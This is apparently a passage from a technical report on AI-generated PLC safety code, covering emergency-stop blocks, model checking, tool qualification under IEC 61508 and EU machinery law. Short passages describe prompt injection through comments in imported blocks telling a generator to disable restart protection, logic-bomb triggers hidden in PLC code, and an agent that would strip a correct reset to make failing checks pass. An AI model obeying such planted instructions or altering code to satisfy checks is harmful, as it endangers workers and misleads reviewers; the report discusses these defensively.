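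PLCopen's emergency-stop block, `SF_EmergencyStop`, sets its output to 0 when someone presses the emergency-stop button. After the button is released, the output returns to 1 only when the reset signal changes from 0 to 1. Schneider Electric describes the same sequence for its version. If the reset signal is stuck at 1, for example because someone has taped the reset button down, the block reports an error and keeps the output at 0.

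A generator that uses this block only has to connect signals and set parameters. `S_AutoReset` controls whether the block waits for a reset. The default is FALSE, which makes the block wait, so a generator that omits the parameter produces a safe result. To repeat the restart error, it has to set `S_AutoReset` to TRUE. Phoenix Contact warns that the output then comes back automatically after the release. The program still compiles, but a reviewer can find a TRUE at that input much more easily than a missing piece of logic.

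PLCopen also limits what engineers can put around the blocks. At its Basic Level, they can use certified blocks, AND, OR, counters, and timers with fixed times, but not NOT, arithmetic, comparisons, or jumps. The Extended Level adds these and Structured Text, but code written at that level needs much more verification. A plant that lets a generator write safety logic should keep that logic at the Basic Level.

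Special data types catch some bad connections. PLCopen gives safety signals the type SAFEBOOL and ordinary ones the type BOOL. Combining the two with AND can produce a safety signal, but combining them with OR can't. A tool that enforces this rule would reject the dangerous line from the badly designed cell, `DoorOK := DoorClosed OR DataToSafety.Setup`. It would still accept `Power := DoorClosed OR StopReleased`, since both inputs are safety signals.

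### Errors that certified blocks leave

A certified block can't detect that it has the wrong signal. If a generator connects it to the neighbouring cell's emergency stop, the program still compiles because the types match. Pressing every button during the acceptance test will reveal the mistake.

It is harder to notice that the generator has connected only one of the button's two contacts, because the button still works in every ordinary test. If that contact sticks closed years later, pressing the button does nothing. Phoenix Contact says that its emergency-stop block doesn't check for short circuits between the two channels, and tells engineers to add a block called Equivalent, which compares them. Some input modules make this comparison themselves, so the reviewer has to check the hardware settings as well as the program. A tester can find the fault by disconnecting one contact at a time.

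The generator can also set wrong parameters in other blocks. The block described in ABB's *SF_OutControl* combines the release from the safety blocks with the run command from the standard program. By default, it requires the run command to change from 0 to 1 after every safety stop. In the sleeve example, a command that stayed at 1 would not restart the conveyor, even with `S_AutoReset` set to TRUE. But if the generator also sets `StaticControl` to TRUE, the block no longer requires this change, and the conveyor can restart. An assumption that the cell should restart by itself could lead the generator to set both parameters to TRUE.

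A generator that has learned from older programs could easily leave out a newer PLCopen block for reset buttons. In the first version of PLCopen's specification, a reset took effect when someone pressed the button, while ISO 13849-1 calls for it to take effect on release. German safety experts judged the two equally safe, but some assessors disagreed, and a few installations failed approval. PLCopen has since added the block, which requires a complete press and release lasting between 0.35 and 2 seconds by default.

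This block would also ignore the faulty reset bit from the earlier example if each pulse lasted only one scan. If the bit stayed on for half a second each time, the block would accept it as a press, because it checks how long the signal lasts and not whether a person caused it.

Missing functions are the hardest errors to see. PLCopen has a block for checking the contactor feedback, but if the generator leaves it out, the robot cell works normally until a contactor sticks. The compiler has no list of the safety functions the cell needs, so the reviewer has to go through the risk assessment and find each function in the program.

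Engineers can also create their own reusable blocks, and Siemens points out that a plant has to accept each one only once. This saves a lot of work if the block is correct. If a generated block contains the restart error and the reviewer misses it, a plant that uses the block in 40 cells has the error in all 40.

### One model for the specification, the code and the tests

A plant might ask the same model to turn the engineer's request into a specification, write the program and then write the tests. For the emergency stop, it could produce this:

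- **Specification:** When the operator releases the button, the safety output returns to 1.
- **Code:** `StopOK := StopReleased;`
- **Test:** Press the button and expect 0. Release it and expect 1.

The three agree, so the test passes. More tests wouldn't help if they all came from the same specification. The gripper program described earlier failed this way because the model had misread a sensor signal in both the code and the rules for checking it.

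Testing catches more errors when the tester's mistakes are independent of the programmer's. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer and a tester each misunderstand the reset requirement in 1 of 20 projects. If their mistakes are independent, both misunderstand it in 1 of 400 projects. If one model with the same error rate does both jobs and always interprets the requirement the same way, every wrong program comes with a wrong test, and the error gets through in 1 of 20 projects. The rate for a real model is probably between these two, because it doesn't give the same answer every time. Two models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but both have probably learned from many of the same public programs.

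People can also make the same mistakes as each other, especially if the specification is unclear. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, describe a project that used three separate teams for this reason. Engineers at GSI, a German particle accelerator centre, wrote the requirements. One team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote the program, and another verified it.

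Across several CERN projects, the most common cause of discrepancies between program and requirements was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers wanted, but they hadn't written it down correctly. For example, two rules may set the same output without saying which has priority. In the robot cell, the rules could be "reset turns `StopOK` on" and "the emergency stop turns it off". If someone presses reset while the emergency stop is still pressed, the rule that the controller runs last determines the output. An independent team is likely to ask which rule should take priority, whereas a single model may put the rules in some order without flagging the conflict.

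The best protection is for a person to write the expected behaviour from the risk assessment before seeing the generated code. The scan table above would be enough for the emergency stop. It also helps to check that the tests catch errors. Kim and colleagues used 542 targeted counterexamples when they validated their benchmark of simulated machines. A plant can do something similar by setting `S_AutoReset` to TRUE in a copy of a correct program and running all the tests. If they still pass, they do not detect the restart error.

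### What model checking proves

A model checker can examine far more situations than a tester can. The emergency-stop line has two inputs, so each scan has four possible combinations, and ten scans have 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible sequences. The checker checks them all, but only against the rules someone gives it.

Both versions of the line satisfy the rule "while the button is in, `StopOK` is 0", because both require `StopReleased` to be 1. A checker would correctly report that the generated program obeys the rule, but the conveyor would still restart.

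A better rule is "`StopOK` changes from 0 to 1 only when someone presses reset". The generated line breaks this rule in scan 4. A checker might report a shorter example, in which the controller starts up with the button released and `StopOK` goes from 0 to 1 in the first scan.

The correct line always obeys this rule. If `StopOK` was 0 and nobody presses reset, the bracket is 0 OR 0, which is 0. `StopReleased` AND 0 is also 0, so `StopOK` stays 0. This is true however many scans came before, so the rule holds for as long as the machine runs.

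The rule can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A model might write a rule that requires an automatic restart, such as "`StopOK` is 1 whenever the button is released". The check then passes the generated line and rejects the correct one. An agent told to fix every failed check would remove the reset from a correct program.

Even if the rule is right, the proof covers only the program's logic. It doesn't show that the electrician connected the right button, that the conveyor stops quickly enough, or that the cell has all the safety functions it needs.

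### A real safety program

The project at GSI shows that model checking works on a complete safety program. The program keeps people out of areas where they could be exposed to particle beams and radiation. It has too many possible configurations to test them all. People wrote the program, but the same method would work on generated code.

The program uses Siemens blocks, including ESTOP1, and Siemens keeps their code hidden. A model checker needs an exact description of what each block does, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues built replacements. For each block, they studied the manual, ran the original in a simulator, recorded how its outputs changed, and wrote a version with visible code. They then used CERN's model checker, PLCverif, to confirm that their version behaved the same way as the original in every recorded situation. The replacement for the block that monitors contactor feedback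 took about 100 lines of code and six recordings of 25 cycles each.

By the end, the program matched all the formal requirements. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete, real safety-critical PLC project. They don't report how many discrepancies they found or how long the work took, so a plant can't easily estimate the cost. The proof also depends on the replacement blocks. If ESTOP1 does something unusual that the simulations never triggered, the replacement may not reproduce it.

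Users can't force safety inputs in the simulator, so the team connected the block's inputs to an ordinary data block and changed the values there. An agent that tests safety code this way has to remove the connection before release. Otherwise the standard program could control the emergency-stop signal.

### Hidden triggers

A program can also contain a fault that appears only under a rare condition. An attacker could plant one, possibly by hiding instructions in a document that the generator reads, or the generator could create one by accident. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) tested a way of finding such faults.

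In one example, a block correctly compares two numbers unless the first is 12, in which case it enters an endless loop. In a safety program, the watchdog would end the loop and switch the outputs off. In a more dangerous example, when an input reaches 77, a block switches on two actuators that must never be on together. A guard-door block could similarly report "closed" whenever the part counter stands at 77. An ordinary door test would almost certainly miss this.

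ESBMC-PLC+ is a model checker for PLC programs. Dantas and colleagues made the code inside such blocks visible to it and added a limit on loops. The checker then either finds an input that triggers the fault or tries to prove that none exists. The proof uses k-induction, which shows that a rule holds for the first few scans and that whenever it holds for that many scans in a row, it also holds for the next one.

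| Test programs | Hidden triggers found |
|---|---|
| Public set from another research group | 30 of 30 |
| Set generated for the study | 155 of 155 |
| Water treatment, first release | 149 of 150 |
| Water treatment, later version | 73 of 150 |

The programs in the study's own set use only true/false values and whole numbers. The model checker typically took 70 ms per program and raised no false alarms on the 155 harmless ones. This is encouraging for safety programs, which mostly consist of the same kind of logic. The checker also found disguised triggers, such as "the input times itself is 144" instead of "the input is 12". It found all five versions of this trigger, while a simple search for suspicious patterns found one.

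The water treatment results are less reassuring. In the later version, some loops repeatedly multiply a number by itself, and the checker runs out of time. For the first release's figure of 149, the checker had to approximate some instructions to read the programs, so its "safe" verdicts there aren't strict proofs. In the stricter setting, it found only 75.

ESBMC-PLC+ would not find the emergency-stop error without a rule that the error breaks, because the generated line contains no endless loop and doesn't switch on two conflicting actuators. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a fault if the program always finishes its scan and breaks no stated rule.

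### No published study of generated safety programs

A search of research preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model wrote or edited certified safety logic. The search didn't cover the trade press or company reports, so a vendor may have tried this and published the results there.

The closest work is on production code, such as the agent built by Kersting and Benndorf and the programs that Kim and colleagues simulated.

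Nobody has published how often current models get the reset wrong, with or without certified blocks. Finding out would be fairly cheap, because researchers wouldn't need a machine or a safety PLC. They could describe the same emergency stop in 100 different ways, ask several models to write the logic, and check every answer against the rule about resets.

### Should a plant allow it?

One argument for letting a generator write the safety program is that people make careless mistakes in repetitive work. An engineer connecting the twelfth guard door of the day may copy the block from the eleventh and forget to change one signal. A generator doesn't get tired, but it also makes mistakes. At GPT-5's error rate in ABB's study of function block diagrams, a safety program with 100 connections would be missing one or two. Newer models may do better, and nobody measured how many connections engineers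 miss. An ordinary script that fills in a template from a list of doors would avoid most copying mistakes without a language model.

A model can improve the review by checking every block after every change and flagging any `S_AutoReset` input set to TRUE. This is a good use of a model, but it doesn't require the model to write the program. A person can write the safety logic and have a model look for mistakes, which keeps the author and the reviewer separate. The engineer shouldn't skip the human review just because the model found no mistakes.

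Formal checks offer the most convincing case for generated safety programs. If a person writes the rules and a model checker proves that the program satisfies them, it matters much less who wrote the program. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues hope eventually to generate programs that are correct by construction, directly from formal requirements. But someone still has to think of every rule. HSE attributed far more incidents to inadequate specification than to design and implementation, so better code would address the smaller problem.

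*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) argues that generated PLC code is often hard to interpret, which makes it harder to verify. This is a fair objection to long programs in Structured Text, but a much weaker one to a page of certified blocks joined by AND and OR. The review also relies on results from GPT-4, whose code often failed to compile, a problem that current models have largely overcome.

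The same review warns about prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions from an attacker. For example, a comment in an imported block could contain an instruction to turn off the restart protection. A plant can reduce this risk with a script that rejects any program in which `S_AutoReset` or a similar parameter has a value that isn't on an approved list. The script doesn't read comments, so instructions hidden in them can't affect it. It won't catch an attack that uses only permitted settings, such as connecting the wrong emergency stop.

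A more lasting objection is that engineers who rely on generators may lose the skill to check the generated code. Engineers can already use certified blocks without knowing the code inside because an independent body has examined them, but perhaps nobody outside the plant will ever examine the generated connections between those blocks. The engineer who accepts the program has to notice if a reset is missing, and people learn to do this largely by writing such logic and seeing it fail. A plant that allows generated safety code should therefore have its engineers write some safety code themselves.

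## What standards and law require of AI-written safety code

A plant that uses an AI code generator to write safety logic still has to convince an assessor that the result meets the standards. The main standards for machine controls contain no rules for language models, so the assessor has to fit the generator into older categories. The assessor can either treat it as a software tool, like a compiler, and demand evidence about the tool itself, or treat it like a human programmer whose code is checked by colleagues.

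### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508-3 divides the software that engineers use to develop a safety system into three classes, according to what an error in the tool can do. El-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk from the testing company UL Solutions, gives definitions and examples:

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Example | A language model in this role |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the running code, directly or indirectly | Text editor without code generation | Tidies up the written requirements |
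| T2 | Leave an existing error undetected | Static analysis tool, which searches code for faults without running it | Reviews the safety program |
| T3 | Put an error into the running code | Optimising compiler | Writes the safety program |

An engineering tool such as TIA Portal is a T3 tool because it compiles the safety program. Users of a T3 tool need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and they must qualify each new version. Machine builders usually get this evidence from the vendor. For example, Danfoss' *PLUS+1 Development tools IEC 61508 2010 certificate of version 10.0.x* covers Structured Text, Ladder and Function Block Diagram, but not C code from outside the tool. Such a certificate applies to the tool and does not show that an engineer's ladder logic is correct.

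El-Sayed criticises the rules for exempting T1 tools from qualification and risk analysis even if their errors could affect safety. A model that turns an engineer's request into a specification could arguably pass as T1, because it writes no code. But if it leaves a required reset out of the specification, the programmer will not implement the reset and the tester will not check for it.

### Is a generator a tool or an author?

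Suppose a generator has written the faulty emergency-stop line from earlier, `StopOK := StopReleased;`. The argument for calling the generator a T3 tool goes like this:

1. A T3 tool is one whose output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the running safety code.
2. The line goes through the compiler into the controller, where it helps to switch the contactors.
3. The generator is therefore a T3 tool.
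4. A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification.
5. A language model has no specification that determines the right output for every request, so nobody can produce that evidence.
6. Nobody may therefore use a generator for safety code.

The argument for treating it as an author starts from the purpose of the rules:

1. Compilers need qualification because people don't normally read their output. A reviewer who reads the ladder diagram won't see an error in the machine code.
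2. A generator's output is the ladder diagram itself, so the reviewer can read all of it.
3. The standards already assume that authors make mistakes, and rely on specifications, reviews and tests to find them.
4. The compiler remains a qualified tool, whoever wrote the diagram.
5. A generated program is therefore acceptable if it passes the same reviews and tests as a person's.

The standard's wording favours T3. Its phrase "directly or indirectly" covers code that a compiler still has to translate, and El-Sayed's T1 examples exclude tools that generate code. The next edition will probably be clearer. The draft scope on the page *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, includes any software "used to develop a safety-related system". In El-Sayed's summary of the draft, the highest impact class consists of automated transformation or generation tools that can introduce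 errors into a safety function.

A language model also lacks the kind of specification a compiler has. The definition of a programming language determines what a compiled program must do, but a request to make the cell "ready again" leaves open whether someone has to press reset. A long record of correct programs could partly make up for this. To show with 95% confidence that a generator gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 safety programs wrong, a plant would need about 3,000 programs in a row without an error, because a generator that gets 1 in 1,000 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of producing such a run (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The plant would have to start counting again with every new version of the model. El-Sayed uses similar statistics for software in operation and arrives at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1.

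But a ban doesn't follow. Where evidence about a T3 tool is missing, IEC 61508-3 accepts effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause. Reading the generated diagram against the specification is such a measure, and so is testing it. The draft that El-Sayed presented also rewards checks. For a generation tool at the third of four levels of safety impact, which seem to correspond to SILs, the confidence the tool needs depends on where its users can detect its errors:

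| Where users detect the tool's errors | Confidence level needed |
|---|---|
| In its direct input or output, such as the generated diagram | 1 |
| In data derived from these, such as the compiled program | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

At level 3, evidence of how the developers specified and verified the tool becomes highly recommended. If the final text keeps these rules, a plant whose staff read every generated diagram would therefore need much less evidence about the model.

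Functional safety standards require competent people as well as checked code, and IEC (2026) lists more detailed competence requirements among the changes in the new edition. A model has no training record and nobody can hold it responsible, which weakens the argument for treating it as the author. The engineer who adopts a generated line therefore has to count as its author and can't also be its independent reviewer. A plant that hoped to have one engineer prompt the generator and approve the result will need a second person.

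Both arguments lead to nearly the same work in practice. A plant should list the generator as an unqualified T3 tool and check all of its output as it would check a new colleague's. The T3 classification mainly adds records, such as the model's version and settings. Wei (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argues that model-written code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification under IEC 61508. That is probably right, but the problem is the minimal review rather than the use of a generator, which Wei's own method also includes. In that method, software extracts formal descriptions from the generated Java code, three different verifiers check them, and each failure becomes a prompt for another attempt.

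### ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061

Few machine builders work directly from IEC 61508-3. For the safety program of a robot cell, they use ISO 13849-1:2023 or IEC 62061, which have simpler rules for programs on an already certified controller. ISO 13849-1 has basic measures for every PL and additional measures from PL c upwards. The robot cell needs PL d or e, so all of them apply.

The work starts with a written specification, which someone has to review. For the emergency stop, it should include the required PL, how quickly the contactors must open, the input signals, the response to faults and the condition for a reset. A one-line prompt contains almost none of this.

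Both standards set the lightest requirements for limited variability languages, such as Ladder and Function Block Diagram, in which an engineer mainly combines ready-made functions. C is a full variability language, in which a programmer can write almost anything. Under ISO 13849-1, a safety program in C has to meet the stricter rules for a controller's built-in software, and at PL e these rules refer to IEC 61508-3. Models are trained on far more C than Ladder, but a plant that chooses C for that reason will have to provide much more evidence that its program meets the standard.

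Reviewers have to check the code written for the particular machine, but not the code inside validated library blocks. Testers then run black-box tests, which compare the program's behaviour with the specification without examining its code. For PL d and e, ISO 13849-1 recommends extra tests around the limits. If the reset block accepts presses of 0.35 to 2 seconds, a tester might try 0.3, 0.4, 1.9 and 2.1 seconds.

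Validation is the final check of the whole safety function against its specification. Under ISO 13849-1, the people who do it must be independent of the design, though they can work for the same company. IEC 62061 sets minimum levels of independence that rise with the SIL. Using a second session of the AI model that wrote the code to validate it wouldn't meet the purpose of these rules.

After a change, engineers analyse its impact and repeat the affected reviews and tests. This can take longer when a generator makes the change. An engineer who corrects a timer changes one number, whereas a generator may return the whole block with new variable names and different connections, all of which need checking. A plant can have the model propose single edits, and can reject any update that changes more than the request requires. IEC (2025) put an amendment to IEC 62061 to a final vote that ended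 on 16 January 2026, but the amendment is only four pages long and is unlikely to change much of this.

### A compiler with a proof

The nuclear industry shows how much evidence a code-producing tool can have. Framatome's TELEPERM XS is a control platform for systems such as those that shut down a reactor. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how it turns a diagram into machine code:

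1. An engineer draws a function block diagram, using more than 100 types of qualified block.
2. A conventional code generator, with no language model in it, turns the diagram into a C program.
3. A separate program, the verifier, compares the C program with the diagram.
4. A compiler called CompCert translates the C program into machine code.

Once the diagram is finished, nobody may intervene in the remaining steps. The verifier reads the C program and lists every block, parameter, input, output and connection. This list must match the diagram exactly. The verifier also checks the order in which the program calls the blocks. If the robot cell's emergency-stop block feeds an AND block, the program has to call the emergency-stop block first, or the AND would use a value from the previous cycle. Blocks that don't depend on each other can run in any order. The verifier shares no source code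 with the code generator, because a fault in shared code could both cause an error and conceal it.

CompCert comes with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the C program. A program called Rocq checks this proof whenever someone builds the compiler from source. The proof does not cover a few parts of the compiler, including code that expands instructions for copying memory. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of that code with a proven step. The change also made the functions that route input signals 1.64 times as fast on average, but Framatome must do more work before using it in its product.

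Even this evidence doesn't replace validation of the whole system. If an engineer mistakenly sets `S_AutoReset` to TRUE in the diagram, the toolchain will translate the diagram correctly and the mistake will remain in the resulting code.

A language model can't supply the central part of this evidence. The verifier can compare a diagram with C code because both have an exact meaning. A language model starts from a sentence such as "make the cell ready again", which has no exact meaning, so nobody can prove that the resulting diagram preserves it. Language models also lack a proof covering all their possible outputs, like the one CompCert has.

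However, a model could be useful for translating one exact description of a program into another. In Chamois-CompCert, an extended version of the compiler, code that has not been proved correct produces some of the optimisations, and a proven checker accepts each one only if the program's meaning stays the same. A language model could convert an accepted ladder program into a function block diagram, and a checker could compare the two. The plant would then need strong evidence for the checker but hardly any for the model.

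### AI that writes the code and AI that runs in the machine

An AI code generator is used before the machine starts, and the controller then runs fixed logic that people can read and test. AI can also run inside a safety function, such as a camera system that recognises people and stops the robot. That system might miss someone in an unusual coat years after acceptance, and reviewers cannot read its decision logic in a ladder diagram.

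ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses both uses. It contains guidance, not requirements, and assigns each use of AI to a level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Runs in the safety system | Camera that detects people |
| B | Helps develop the safety system | Generator that writes the guard-door logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Generator that changes the conveyor's speed |
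| D | Can't affect the safety function, thanks to sufficient separation | Generator that writes messages for the operator screen |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is due to turn this guidance into requirements. According to BSI, the draft of the new IEC 61508-1 applies to class I software, and to class II software when combined with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The current 2010 edition has much less on AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards.

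The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. Its special rules on AI cover systems that run in the machine and have what the Regulation calls self-evolving behaviour. An outside body must assess machine-learning systems of this kind if they perform safety functions. These rules don't cover a generated ladder program, because it doesn't change by itself once it is in the controller. The Regulation's ordinary safety requirements still apply to the program, whoever wrote it.

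A code generator is also unlikely to count as a safety component under the EU's AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users or automate work don't count. A general coding assistant clearly falls into that group. A product sold specifically for writing guard-door logic is harder to classify, though it would still run on the engineer's computer and not in the machine.

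### Status in December 2026

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some notices still give 14 January, the date before a correction, according to IBF Solutions. Manufacturers had asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to delay the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027 because the relevant standards would arrive too late. The *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* asked for at least 24 more months for the assessment of AI systems.

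The 2026 amendment moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission still has to write these requirements. The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date.

| Document | Status | AI that writes safety code | AI inside a safety function |
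|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Current | Rules for support tools | Advice against AI fault correction |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Not yet published | New rules for support tools | Technology classes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Guidance | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 | Comments closed in April 2026 | Examples may cover it | Examples |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No special rules | Special rules for self-evolving systems |
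| AI requirements under the Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Not covered | Covered |

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. According to IEC, the new edition puts its rules for support tools in a normative annex, which users have to follow, and adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). A plant that starts using a code generator now would do well to keep records that also satisfy the new rules.

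### Who signs and who is liable

Suppose an AI generator changes the guard-door delay from 0.5 s to 5 s, and an engineer loads the new program. The program's signature changes, so the program needs a new acceptance. The engineer who adopted the change signs as its author, and an independent person signs for the validation. They should add the generator's version to the usual acceptance records. The generator can't sign, because only a person or a company can take legal responsibility.

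The machine builder is responsible for a safety program written before delivery, even if an AI model wrote it. The builder signs the EU declaration of conformity, which states that the machine, including its safety program, complies with the law.

A plant that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after delivery takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or new measures for the machine's stability or strength. The 5 s delay increases the risk. If the plant keeps it and adds a lock that holds the door shut until the robot has stopped, the safety program has to control the lock, so the change probably qualifies. The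 plant then has to assess the modified part, sign its own declaration and apply the CE marking. Shortening the delay to 0.4 s would also change the safety program's signature, but it wouldn't normally be a substantial modification, because the power would go off sooner.

The Machinery Regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The log has to cover five years after each upload. If the plant records the signature and the responsible engineer with each entry, an investigator can later find out who accepted the 5 s delay.

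If the delay leads to an injury, several parties may be liable. The employer has a duty to provide safe machines and can't transfer that duty to the generator's supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a company that substantially modifies a machine liable as a manufacturer. A claim against the generator's supplier would be harder to win, because the injured person would have to prove the generator defective and the supplier would blame the engineers who accepted its output.

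Following a standard may not be a complete defence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until the EU lists suitable standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers should base risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology. A court could apply the same reasoning to generated safety code. Researchers have already published how often models write control code that compiles but doesn't work, so a company that skipped independent review could hardly argue that the risk was unknown.
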